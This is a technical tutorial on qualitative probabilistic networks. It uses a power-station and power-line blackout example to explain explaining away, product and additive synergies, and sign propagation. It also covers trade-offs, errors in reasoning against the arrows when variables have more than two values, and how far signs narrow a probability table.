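Explaining away means that a failed station is no more likely in the first situation than in the second. The factor s/(1 − s) appears in both odds and cancels, which leaves p(both)/p(line) ≤ p(station)/p(neither), or

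p(both) · p(neither) ≤ p(station) · p(line)

This is a negative product synergy. With ≥ it is positive, and with = the engineer learns nothing about the station from the news about the line. Henrion and Druzdzel proved in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1991) that the inequality holds exactly when explaining away occurs. Because s has dropped out, the engineer's answer constrains the blackout table even if nobody knows how often the station fails.

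The interview question was slightly different. It asked whether a report of a broken line would make a failed station seem more or less likely to the engineer, who did not know the state of the line. The probability before the report is a weighted average of the probabilities for a broken and an intact line, so the change has the same sign as the difference between those two probabilities.

The cancellation depends on the two faults being independent, which is why the interview includes the independence question. If storms cause both faults, s is larger when the line is broken and no longer cancels.

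For a night without a blackout, the derivation is the same with each probability replaced by one minus itself. The signs for the two kinds of night can differ. Under the noisy-or, for example, the product synergy is negative for a blackout and zero for no blackout. If there is no blackout, any fault that is present must have failed to cause one, and under the noisy-or each fault does so independently of the other. Learning about the line therefore doesn't change the probability of a fault at the station.

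People seem to find it fairly easy to judge how evidence for one cause changes the likelihood of another. Henrion and Druzdzel asked subjects to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a stranger's house and may have either a cold or a cat allergy. Harry notices paw prints, then hears a small dog bark. Most subjects said that the prints make a cold less likely and the barking makes it more likely again, because the dog accounts for the prints. They hardly used numbers. The study was exploratory and used an everyday story, so it doesn't show that experts would judge causes in their own field as reliably.

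### All the inequalities for the blackout

Suppose the engineer gives a plus for both influences, a plus for the additive synergy and a minus for both product synergies.

| Statement | Sign | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the station | + | p(station) ≥ p(neither) and p(both) ≥ p(line) |
| Influence of the line | + | p(line) ≥ p(neither) and p(both) ≥ p(station) |
| Additive synergy | + | p(both) + p(neither) ≥ p(station) + p(line) |
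| Product synergy, blackout | − | p(both) · p(neither) ≤ p(station) · p(line) |
| Product synergy, no blackout | − | [1 − p(both)] · [1 − p(neither)] ≤ [1 − p(station)] · [1 − p(line)] |

Each of the four probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1. The inequalities for influences and additive synergy are linear, meaning they only add and subtract the unknown probabilities. The inequalities for product synergy multiply probabilities together, which makes them harder to compute with.

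The same table can have positive additive synergy, which seems to describe faults that reinforce each other, and negative product synergy, which seems to describe faults that compete. An example is p(neither) = 0.1, p(station) = p(line) = 0.3 and p(both) = 0.7. The sums are 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the additive synergy is positive. The products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the product synergy for a blackout is negative. For no blackout, the products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the product synergy is negative too.

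The two signs differ because additive synergy compares differences and product synergy compares ratios. A broken line raises the probability of a blackout by 0.2 when the station is running and by 0.4 when it has failed, but it multiplies the probability by 3 in the first case and by only 2.3 in the second. If the station fails on one night in ten, the probability that the station has failed during a blackout is 0.25 when the line is intact and about 0.21 when the line is broken.

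The additive synergy also matters if nobody has seen the blackout directly, a case that Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) analyzed in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*. Suppose the engineer receives an automatic alarm that is five times as likely to go off in a blackout as otherwise. With the same table, a broken line now makes a failed station slightly *more* likely, at 0.16 instead of 0.15. The alarm must be more than 11 times as likely in a blackout before explaining away occurs. Druzdzel and Henrion proved that the direction of the influence between the causes is the same for weak and strong evidence of a yes/no effect whenever the additive synergy and the product synergy for the effect's presence have the same sign. An interviewer who asks about product synergy should therefore make clear that the blackout is certain.

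### When another parent is unobserved

If the effect has only two parents, the product inequality is enough. If it has a third parent, the original definition requires the inequality to hold separately for each of the third parent's values. Druzdzel and Henrion found that this definition fails when the third parent's value is unknown.

The numbers below are from their counterexample, with the blackout's variables in place of the abstract ones. The third parent is electricity demand, which is independent of both faults.

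| | Neither fault | One fault | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy demand** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| **Light demand** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| **Unknown, heavy on half of nights** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Under heavy demand, 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 is less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under light demand, 0.99 × 0 = 0 is less than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The product synergy is negative in both cases. But if the engineer doesn't know the demand, the averages in the last row apply, and 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so finding a broken line during a blackout makes a failed station more likely.

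The reason is that the blackout and the state of the line are also evidence about demand. If the station fails on one night in ten, 97% of blackouts with an intact line happen under heavy demand, when the grid often fails without any fault. With a broken line, a quarter of blackouts happen under light demand, and a failed station contributes to about a third of those.

Influences and additive synergies don't have this problem. Their inequalities are linear, so if they hold at each level of demand, they hold for any average over those levels. Product synergy multiplies two averages, so its sign depends on a quadratic function of the probability of heavy demand, which can be negative at both ends and positive in between. In this example it is positive when the probability is between about 0.13 and 0.85.

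Druzdzel and Henrion's new definition therefore also compares probabilities across different values of the unobserved parent. Number that parent's values x1, x2 and so on, and for each pair of values calculate

D(i, j) = p(both | xi) · p(neither | xj) − p(line | xi) · p(station | xj)

When the parent is unobserved, the sign is that of the sum of Pr(xi) · Pr(xj) · D(i, j) over all pairs (i, j). The product synergy is negative if this sum is zero or less for every possible distribution of the parent. They called a matrix D with this property *half negative semi-definite* and proved that the property is necessary and sufficient for explaining away. The original definition examines only the diagonal entries, where i = j.

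For an unobserved parent with two values, the condition is that D(1,1) and D(2,2) are not positive and that D(1,2) + D(2,1) is at most 2 · √(D(1,1) · D(2,2)). The demand example fails the condition because, although its diagonal entries are −0.046 and −0.04, the other two sum to 0.274, which is above the limit of 0.086. A noisy-or always satisfies the condition. Several unobserved parents are treated as one parent with a value for each combination of their values, so the matrix grows quickly, and Druzdzel and Henrion expected that testing larger matrices would need heuristics.

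Few experts could judge a condition that must hold for every distribution of a variable. Two years later, Druzdzel and van der Gaag returned to a simpler definition, which compares the probability of one cause at different values of the other, given the effect and all its other parents. For independent causes, this is the same as the original inequality, so it doesn't settle what happens when a parent is unobserved. It is probably best for the interviewer to state the level of demand in the question and record a separate inequality for each level. If the question leaves demand out, the answer applies to the averages in the last row of the table, and the inequality must include the probability of heavy demand.

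### Strong and weak influences

A plain sign doesn't record how large an influence is. Renooij and van der Gaag (1999), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, divide influences between yes/no variables into strong and weak ones, so that a strong influence can outweigh a weak one of the opposite sign. They use a cut-off δ between 0 and 1. A positive influence is strong if the cause raises the probability of the effect by at least δ for every combination of the other parents, and weak if it raises it by between 0 and δ for every combination. If the station's influence is strong and the line's is weak, the inequalities are:

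p(station) − p(neither) ≥ δ and p(both) − p(line) ≥ δ

0 ≤ p(line) − p(neither) ≤ δ and 0 ≤ p(both) − p(station) ≤ δ

In their example, antibiotics lower the probability of typhoid fever by 0.34, which is a strong negative influence at δ = 0.30.

Some influences are neither strong nor weak. In the table with 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, a failed station raises the probability of a blackout by 0.2 when the line is intact and by 0.4 when it is broken, so one increase is below a cut-off of δ = 0.30 and the other is above it. The influence would be strong at a cut-off of 0.2 and weak at 0.4. A cut-off of 1 always classifies every influence, but it makes them all weak, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A useful cut-off is harder to find when the synergy between two causes is larger.

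Renooij and van der Gaag say that experts can sort influences into strong and weak without anyone choosing a value for δ. If the station's influence is strong and the line's is weak, p(station) − p(neither) is at least δ and p(line) − p(neither) is at most δ. So p(station) ≥ p(line) whatever δ is, which two plain plus signs would not imply.

### Signs that hold only in a stated context

The other refinement limits a sign to certain values of the other parents. Wellman's early conference paper already used such signs. In its medical example, a cure improves the patient's outcome only if the patient has the disease, so the sign applies only in that case. One arrow can have several signs as long as their conditions are mutually exclusive.

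Feelders and van der Gaag define a *context-specific* influence for yes/no variables in the same way as an ordinary one, except that the inequality has to hold only for combinations of parents that match the stated context. In the town with the backup generator, the line has a plus when the station is running and a minus when it has failed:

p(line) ≥ p(neither)

p(both) ≤ p(station)

A zero in a context means that the cause makes no difference there. Feelders and van der Gaag illustrate this with an effect that has three yes/no parents, X1, X2 and X3. X1 has a plus everywhere. X3 has a minus when X1 is absent, and a zero when X1 is present and X2 is absent. The expert says nothing about X2. Write p(101), for example, for the probability of the effect when X1 and X3 are present and X2 is absent. The signs then give

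p(001) ≤ p(000) ≤ p(100) = p(101)

p(011) ≤ p(010) ≤ p(110) and p(011) ≤ p(111)

The zero means that p(100) and p(101) are equal, which removes one unknown. In the second line, p(110) and p(111) are unordered because the expert gave no sign for X3 when both other parents are present. No inequality links the first line to the second, because any such comparison would require a sign for X2.

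## Checking the signs against each other before any number exists

Plain plus and minus signs can't contradict each other, because every inequality behind them allows equality. A table in which p(neither), p(station), p(line) and p(both) are equal satisfies any combination of signs the engineer gives. Searching the signs for contradictions therefore can't reveal which ones are wrong.

The interviewer can still find mistakes by working out what the signs together imply and asking the engineer about it. Signs on two arrows may imply the sign of the effect between two variables that no arrow connects. If the engineer gives the opposite sign for that pair, both signs can hold only if the effect is exactly zero. More likely, one of the earlier signs, an arrow or the new answer is wrong.

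### How signs combine

Suppose the expert answers the independence question by saying that storms cause both faults. The network now has five yes/no variables. A storm makes a broken line and a failed station more likely, each fault makes a blackout more likely, and a blackout makes it less likely that the town's electric trams are running. The arrow from the blackout to the trams has a minus sign, and the other four have a plus. A graph with signs in place of probability tables is called a *qualitative probabilistic network*.

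Effects multiply along a chain. If a storm raises the probability of a broken line by 0.2, and a broken line raises the probability of a blackout by 0.3, the storm raises the probability of a blackout by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 along this path. For yes/no variables A → B → C with no other path from A to C,

Pr(c | a) − Pr(c | not a) = [Pr(b | a) − Pr(b | not a)] · [Pr(c | b) − Pr(c | not b)]

The sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so we can combine the signs without knowing the numbers. The literature writes this operation as ⊗:

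| ⊗ (along a chain) | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

The storm also acts through the station, and the contributions of parallel paths add up. Two positive contributions have a positive sum, but a positive and a negative one can add up to anything if we don't know their sizes. The table for parallel paths, written ⊕, therefore has question marks where a plus meets a minus:

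| ⊕ (parallel paths) | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### Following one observation through the network

Henrion and Druzdzel first traced evidence through a network in this way to explain its results to users. Their early scheme worked only if the graph had at most one path between any two variables. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) extended it to graphs with several paths. The 1993 algorithm finds the effect of an observation on every variable without changing the graph, whereas Wellman's earlier procedure removed variables and reversed arrows until only the variables of interest remained.

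Every variable starts with the sign 0, meaning no change. The observed variable gets a plus if its value is high and a minus if it is low. It then passes a sign to each neighbour, calculated with ⊗ from its own sign and the sign of the arrow between them. The neighbour adds this to its current sign with ⊕ and, if the result is new, passes signs on in the same way. Here is what happens when a crew reports a broken line:

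| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The line is broken | 0 ⊕ + = + | Line: + |
| Line to blackout | + ⊗ + = +, then 0 ⊕ + = + | Blackout: + |
| Blackout to trams | + ⊗ − = −, then 0 ⊕ − = − | Trams: − |
| Line to storm | + ⊗ + = +, then 0 ⊕ + = + | Storm: + |
| Storm to station | + ⊗ + = +, then 0 ⊕ + = + | Station: + |
| Station to blackout | + ⊗ + = +, then + ⊕ + = + | No change, so stop |

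Learning that the line is broken leads us to expect a blackout, but that expectation is not evidence about the station, so the algorithm passes no sign from the blackout to the station. If we already know that the town is dark, learning about one fault does change our belief about the other, and the algorithm treats the product synergy as an extra link between the two faults.

The step from the line to the storm runs against its arrow. For two yes/no variables this is valid, because Bayes' rule gives

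Pr(a | b) − Pr(a | not b) = [Pr(b | a) − Pr(b | not a)] · Pr(a) Pr(not a) / [Pr(b) Pr(not b)]

and the last factor is always positive. The influence therefore has the same sign in both directions.

The procedure is fast even for large networks. A variable's sign can change at most twice, from 0 to plus or minus and then to a question mark, so the algorithm visits each variable at most twice.

### Reading the results back to the expert

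The five variables form ten pairs. Five pairs have an arrow, and the algorithm derives signs for the other five. For example, it gives a minus for the storm and the trams, and a plus for the broken line and the failed station. The interviewer can check the second sign with the engineer by asking, "From what you've told me, hearing that the line is down should make you suspect the station more. Does it?"

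The engineer may say no, because the station stands in a sheltered valley and no storm has ever affected it. In that case, the plus on the arrow from the storm to the station was a mistake, perhaps made because the engineer remembers storms and blackouts together. Deleting the arrow also removes the derived sign. If the engineer says yes, the answer gives some confirmation of two signs.

"It makes no real difference" doesn't contradict a derived plus, since a plus allows an effect of zero. Effects also shrink quickly along a chain. Five arrows that each change a probability by 0.3 produce a combined change of only about 0.002. The interviewer should therefore look for a clear answer in the opposite direction. The check can't detect two wrong signs on the same chain, because they cancel and give the right derived sign.

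Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, in *Zooming in on Trade-offs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, note that builders usually settle the graph before the much harder task of assessing probabilities. They recommend adding signs at that point so that builders can study how the future network will reason. Bolt (2008), in *Bayesian Networks*, adds that the checked signs can then constrain the numbers the expert gives. The swine fever project used case cards to test a similar idea, but on a network that already had all its probabilities. Correcting an error at that stage means finding which of the numbers caused it, while an error in a qualitative network can only be in a sign or an arrow.

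### When two paths disagree

The method often gives no answer. Renooij and van der Gaag illustrate this with a simplified network for a patient who takes antibiotics. The drug makes typhoid fever less likely and a disturbance of the gut bacteria more likely, and both conditions make diarrhoea more likely. The path through typhoid gives − ⊗ + = −, and the path through the gut bacteria gives + ⊗ + = +. Combining them gives − ⊕ + = ?, so the signs don't determine whether antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely, a situation the literature calls a trade-off.

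Trade-offs also arise in the storm network, although none of its arrows seems to oppose another. Suppose the town is already dark when the crew reports the broken line. Explaining away makes a failed station less likely, but the broken line also suggests a storm, which makes a failed station more likely. The algorithm gives the station a question mark. An engineer would also be right to be unsure, because the answer depends on how often storms cause each fault.

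A question mark then spreads, because under the two tables it survives every further step except multiplication by zero. In an example network with 11 variables, Renooij and colleagues found that one observation left six variables with a question mark. Three of these six did not conflict with each other, and any definite sign for one of them would have settled the other two. The researchers call this variable the *pivot*. Their algorithm finds it and reports which two influences on it compete, so the user can see which comparison of strengths would resolve the conflict. In the antibiotics network, the pivot is diarrhoea, so the interviewer can ask a single question: does the drug prevent more diarrhoea by curing typhoid than it causes by disturbing the gut?

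### Resolving trade-offs with strong and weak signs

If an expert has sorted influences into strong and weak, that may be enough to tell which of two opposing paths has the larger effect. A strong influence changes a probability by at least a cut-off δ, and a weak one by at most δ. In the antibiotics network with δ = 0.30, both arrows on the typhoid path are strong and both on the gut path are weak. The typhoid path lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the gut path raises it by at most 0.09, so antibiotics can't make diarrhoea more likely overall. The same argument works for any δ, with δ² in place of 0.09, so nobody has to choose a value.

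The argument depends on the lengths of the paths. If the gut path were a single weak arrow, it could raise the probability by up to 0.30. That might outweigh the guaranteed 0.09, so the answer would again be a question mark. Two strong influences with opposite signs also give a question mark. A chain of one strong and one weak arrow has no guaranteed minimum effect, since a weak influence may be close to zero.

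The order in which signs are added can matter too. Suppose a variable receives a strong plus, a weak plus and a weak minus, each along a single arrow. Adding the two weak signs first gives a question mark, which no later sign can remove. Adding the strong plus to the weak minus first gives a plus, and adding the weak plus then leaves it unchanged.

The strength of an influence also doesn't carry over when we reason against the arrow. Suppose the station fails on one night in 1,000, and the probability of a blackout is 0.8 if it fails and 0.02 if it doesn't. A failure raises the probability of a blackout by 0.78. But a blackout raises the probability of a failure by less than 0.04, because most blackouts have other causes. Renooij and van der Gaag therefore treat the strength of a reversed influence as unknown unless the expert states it.

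They did not expect any qualitative scheme to resolve every trade-off, and they described two alternatives. Simon Parsons proposed marking influences that push a probability to 0 or 1. These override all other influences but are presumably rare. Chao-Lin Liu and Wellman resolved trade-offs by calculating with numbers where necessary, but this requires a complete numerical network, which the interviewer doesn't yet have.

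### Known reversals and plain ignorance

Some question marks come from the expert, not the algorithm. In the town with the backup generator, the sign of the line's influence depends on the state of the station, so the arrow for that influence gets a question mark, just as it would if the engineer didn't know the sign at all. Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Exploiting Non-monotonic Influences in Qualitative Belief Networks*, argue that a network should distinguish a sign that varies from one that is unknown. An expert who says that the sign reverses, and which variable reverses it, gives useful information.

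In their example, from cancer of the oesophagus, the location of the tumour reverses the sign of the influence between spread to distant lymph nodes and cancer in the neck nodes. Doctors classify the spread of a tumour by whether it has reached distant lymph nodes or only nearby ones, and the neck nodes count as nearby for a tumour in the upper third of the oesophagus but distant for one lower down. In the example's illustrative numbers, spread to distant nodes raises the probability of cancer in the neck nodes from 0 to 0.35 for a lower tumour, but reduces it from 1 to 0.95 for an upper one.

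Once we know the reversing variable's value, the influence has a definite sign, which we get by combining the value's sign with the sign of the additive synergy using ⊗. In the generator town, the synergy of the two faults is negative. If the station has failed, the sign of the line's influence is + ⊗ − = −. If the station is running, it is − ⊗ − = +. Context-specific signs give the same result, but both methods work only when somebody has observed the station.

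For the more common case where nobody has, *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs* (Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij) proposes a *situational sign*, which records the direction of the influence given what we know now. In the paper's example, training makes a fit person more likely to feel well (0.90 with training, 0.75 without) and an unfit person less likely (0.05 with, 0.35 without). If 40% of people are fit, the probability of feeling well is 0.39 with training and 0.51 without it, so the situational sign is a minus. It would become a plus if more than two thirds of people were fit.

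New evidence can therefore invalidate a situational sign. The algorithm checks for this by combining the change in the other parent with the additive synergy, using ⊗. If the result matches the situational sign, the sign remains valid. Otherwise the algorithm changes it to a question mark and restarts the propagation with the new sign.

In the generator town, station failures are rare, so the situational sign of the line is a plus. Suppose a crew reports that the line is intact. A storm becomes less likely, and so does a failed station. The check gives − ⊗ − = +, which matches the situational sign, so the sign holds. The algorithm concludes that a blackout is less likely and that the trams are more likely to be running. With an ordinary question mark on the arrow, it could not have determined the direction of either change.

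If the crew reports a broken line instead, a failed station becomes more likely. The check gives + ⊗ − = −, so the situational sign is no longer valid and the blackout gets a question mark. But if an intact line makes a blackout less likely, a broken one must make it more likely, because the overall probability is an average of the two cases. An interviewer who gets a question mark for one value of a yes/no variable should therefore also try the other value.

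*Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2003) combines the two remedies. A definite sign replaces a situational sign that is no longer valid once the variables that can reverse the influence are observed. If the expert can't say which variables these are, the algorithm can require observations of all the other parents, which is safe but may give a weaker result.

Bolt tried situational signs on a network for oesophageal cancer and got more informative results than with ordinary question marks. But the signs came from a network that already had numbers, because no real network built from signs alone was available. An expert would have to judge a situational sign by averaging over the other parent's values, and might do so less reliably.

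### Why reasoning backwards fails with more than two values

All these methods pass signs against the arrows. The formula that justifies this applies to yes/no variables, but much of the literature assumed that influences are also symmetric for variables with more values. In *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, Carter (2022) showed that this assumption is false.

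Carter's counterexample has two variables, X and Y, with three values each. To make it concrete, let X be the wind (1 calm, 2 windy, 3 gale) and Y the supply (1 full power, 2 brownout, 3 blackout). The table gives the probability of each combination:

| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Y = 1** | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| **Y = 2** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Y = 3** | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
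| **Total** | 0.325 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 1 |

Dividing each entry by its column total gives the distribution of the supply for each strength of wind, and dividing by the row total gives the distribution of the wind for each state of the supply:

| Given value | Pr(Y ≥ 2 given X) | Pr(Y ≥ 3 given X) | Pr(X ≥ 2 given Y) | Pr(X ≥ 3 given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.385 | 0.231 | 0.529 | 0.176 |
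| **2** | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| **3** | 0.727 | 0.364 | 0.727 | 0.364 |

Both columns for the supply rise, so wind has a positive influence on supply trouble. But the probability of "windy or worse" rises from 0.529 at full power to 0.833 in a brownout, then falls to 0.727 in a blackout, so the supply has no positive influence on the wind. A blackout is weaker evidence of wind than a brownout because calm days have more blackouts than brownouts in this table. Perhaps equipment that fails in good weather tends to fail completely.

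Carter traces the error to a theorem about a stronger property, the *monotone likelihood ratio*. Variables X and Y have this property if, for any two values of Y, the probability of X given the higher value divided by its probability given the lower value never falls as X rises. In the example, the ratio for a blackout compared with a brownout falls from 1.64 on a calm day to 1.09 in a gale. The likelihood ratio property is symmetric and implies a positive influence in both directions, but a positive influence doesn't imply the property. Wellman's 1990 article treated the two as equivalent, and Druzdzel and Henrion then used the supposed equivalence to prove symmetry.

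The error affects an example from Druzdzel and Henrion's paper, a network for a space shuttle engine. They concluded that a high reading on a temperature probe makes a high temperature near the fuel system's tanks more likely, and therefore makes a leak more likely. Carter supposes that the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and that the probe is exact except for a rare fault that produces a random reading between 5 and 10. A reading of 4.9 can't come from the fault, so it proves that the temperature is 4.9. A reading of 9 leaves a small chance that the temperature is below 4. The higher reading therefore makes a temperature of 4 or above less likely, so the sign for the temperature becomes a question mark, as does every sign derived from it.

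When variables have several values, the inequalities that an influence puts on its own table still hold, because they compare distributions in the direction of the arrow. Derived signs also hold if every step follows the arrows. In the storm network, a storm still makes both faults, and therefore a blackout, more likely. But when the observation is the broken line, the derived sign for the storm may be wrong, and so may the signs for the station, the blackout and the trams. If an engineer rejects one of these signs, the interviewer can't conclude that anything is wrong with the original signs.

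Carter suggests three repairs. One is to reduce each variable to two values by choosing a threshold. In the wind example, we could distinguish only between a blackout and no blackout. The probability of "windy or worse" is then 0.727 in a blackout and 0.655 otherwise, which is the expected order. But a threshold can make the graph incorrect. If we record only whether the wind is "windy or worse", the two faults remain dependent even when we know the recorded value, since both are more likely in a gale. The missing arrow between them is then no longer justified.

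Another repair is to use a stronger, symmetric definition of a sign, such as the likelihood ratio property. Many pairs of variables that people would call positively related don't satisfy it, and an expert who says "more likely" may not mean something that strict. A definition could also require a positive influence in both directions, but researchers would first have to check that signs still combine correctly along chains.

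The remaining repair keeps the definition but weakens the conclusion. If X has a positive influence on Y, the two are at least *associated*, meaning that their scores don't correlate negatively under any scoring in which higher values never get lower scores. The interviewer can still tell the engineer that trouble with the supply and strong wind tend to go together, but not that strong wind becomes more likely with each worse state of the supply.

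## How far signs and synergies alone narrow a probability table

Once the interviewer has checked the signs with the engineer, the interviewer can use them to help fill in the blackout table. Signs narrow the possible combinations of the four probabilities much more than they narrow the range of any one probability. The engineer's five signs exclude 47 of every 48 possible tables, but p(neither), p(station), p(line) and p(both) can each still be anything from 0 to 1.

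### Why no single probability gets a bound

Plain signs can't contradict one another, because a constant table, one with four equal probabilities, satisfies them all. Constant tables also show why the signs set no bounds. Put any number c between 0 and 1 in all four cells, and every inequality from the interview holds as an equality:

- Influences: c ≥ c
- Additive synergy: c + c ≥ c + c
- Product synergy, blackout: c · c ≤ c · c
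- Product synergy, no blackout: (1 − c) · (1 − c) ≤ (1 − c) · (1 − c)

Since c can be any number, the signs give no probability an upper limit below 1 or a lower limit above 0. Reversing any of the signs doesn't change this.

The argument also covers effect variables with several values, if every combination of parent values gets the same distribution. It extends to whole networks, because if every table is constant in this way, all the variables are independent and every sign, whether on one arrow or derived from several, holds with an effect of zero. Feelders and van der Gaag relied on this when they gave all the probabilities in a network the same starting value, because doing so could not violate any sign.

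An engineer who says "more likely" rarely means "or equally likely", so we might read the signs as strict inequalities. The signs can then contradict each other. For example, if both faults strictly raise the probability of a blackout, a strictly positive product synergy for the blackout rules out a strictly negative additive synergy. But strict signs don't narrow the ranges. The table 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.5201 satisfies all five of the engineer's signs strictly, and we can build a similar table around any other number between 0 and 1. We get a bound only when the expert gives the size of an effect. If the expert says the station has a strong influence, with a cut-off of 0.30, then p(station) must be at least 0.30.

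### The blackout table, one sign at a time

To measure how much the signs narrow the table, suppose that all tables are equally likely before the interview. Each of the four probabilities is then an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, with an expected value of 0.5.

Four random numbers can come in 24 orders, all equally likely. Plus signs on both influences require p(neither) to be the lowest and p(both) the highest, and leave the other two in either order. Two of the 24 orders fit, so the signs leave 1/12 of all possible tables by volume.

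Four random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into five gaps with the same average length, 1/5, so the sorted points lie on average at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest is p(neither) and the highest is p(both). The probabilities for the station and the line are each equally likely to be second or third, so both average 0.5. The expected values have moved from 0.5 each to 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

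The positive additive synergy requires p(both) + p(neither) to be at least p(station) + p(line). This means that when the four probabilities are sorted, the gap between the top two must be at least as long as the gap between the bottom two. Without this constraint, either gap is equally likely to be the longer one, so the synergy halves the volume to 1/24. The two gaps total 0.4 on average, and the shorter one averages a quarter of that total. The lower gap therefore now averages 0.1 and the upper one 0.3, which puts the sorted points at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on average. Averaging the middle two gives expected values of 0.2 for p(neither), 0.4 for both p(station) and p(line), and 0.8 for p(both).

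To apply the product synergies, let n, s and l be the three smaller probabilities divided by p(both). The signs so far require n to be at least s + l − 1 and at most the smaller of s and l. The negative product synergy for a blackout lowers the upper limit to s · l. Averaged over all values of s and l, the width of the range allowed for n falls from 1/6 to 1/12. This halves the volume again, to 1/48, and lowers the expected value of p(neither) to 0.13. The other three expected values do not change.

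The engineer's last sign, the negative product synergy for a night without a blackout, removes nothing. The two positive influences and the positive additive synergy already imply it, because together they guarantee that

[1 − p(station)] · [1 − p(line)] − [1 − p(both)] · [1 − p(neither)] ≥ [p(both) − p(station)] · [p(both) − p(line)]

and the right-hand side is never negative. An interviewer who has those three signs can skip the question about a night without a blackout, or ask it as a check. A clear plus in reply would mean that one of the answers is wrong.

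| Signs so far | Share of tables left | p(neither) | p(station) | p(line) | p(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both influences + | 1/12 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Additive synergy + | 1/24 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product synergy, blackout − | 1/48 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product synergy, no blackout − | 1/48 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

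The values still vary widely around these averages. With both influences known, the middle 90% of values for p(station) runs from 0.14 to 0.86, compared with 0.05 to 0.95 at the start. The two influences only affect which of four random numbers goes in which cell, so the average of the four entries has exactly the same distribution as before, and we learn nothing about whether blackouts are common or rare.

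### Three causes and more

Suppose a blown transformer is a third cause, also with a plus sign. The table now has eight entries, one for each possible set of faults. The signs mean that adding a fault to a set never lowers the probability, so each set's entry must be at least as large as the entry for any of its subsets.

In every permitted order, the entry for no faults comes first and the entry for all three comes last. If the three single faults all come before the three pairs, there are 6 × 6 = 36 orders. Otherwise, one pair comes before the single fault it doesn't include, as when the station and the line together rank below the transformer alone. There are three choices for that single fault, two orders for the other two single faults and two orders for the remaining pairs, which makes 12. The total is 48 of the 40,320 possible orders, or 1 in 840.

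For larger tables, a computer can count the permitted orders recursively. The highest entry in any permitted order must be one that no other entry has to exceed. For each entry that could be highest, the program counts the permitted orders of the other entries, then adds these counts together. Brouwer and Christensen (2017) ran this recursion for up to seven causes in *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions*. The counts below for two to five causes are from Madore's *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*.

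| Causes, all + | Entries | Permitted orders | Share of tables left | Equivalent cut per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 12 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 1 in 840 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,680,384 | 1 in 12.5 million | 2.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 14,807,804,035,657,359,360 | 1 in 18 quadrillion | 3.2 |

The shares are the same for any mixture of plus and minus signs, because swapping the names of a cause's two values reverses its sign. A missing sign makes the remaining share much larger. If the engineer has no opinion about the transformer, the table splits into two unrelated halves of four entries each, and the share left is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144 instead of 1/840.

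The volume for any set of comparisons between probabilities, not only a complete set of signs, is the number of permitted orders divided by the number of all orders. Chan and Pak (2023) attribute this formula to Stanley in *Linear extensions of finite posets*. They also note that counting the permitted orders is computationally hard in general, so larger or less regular tables may need an estimate.

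### Why the region shrinks and the ranges do not

The last column of the table shows how the share of probability tables that remain can be tiny even when we know only a modest amount about each entry. If we cut the range of each of 16 probabilities to 1/2.8 of its length, independently of the others, we would keep about 1 probability table in 12.5 million, because the reductions multiply. Each added cause doubles the number of factors. With three causes, the share is 1 in 840, but the standard deviation of the probability of a blackout after a single fault falls only from 0.29 to 0.18.

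The signs tie the entries to one another, so learning one entry narrows the rest. Before any entry is known, each can still take any value from 0 to 1, because the permitted region, though long and thin, contains every constant table from all zeros to all ones.

The corners of the region make its shape easier to see. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, describe how a region bounded by linear inequalities consists of all the weighted averages of its corner points. For two positive influences, the corners are six tables that contain only zeros and ones, each of which is a fixed rule for when the town loses power:

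| Rule | p(neither) | p(station) | p(line) | p(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only with both faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whenever the line is broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whenever the station has failed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With either fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

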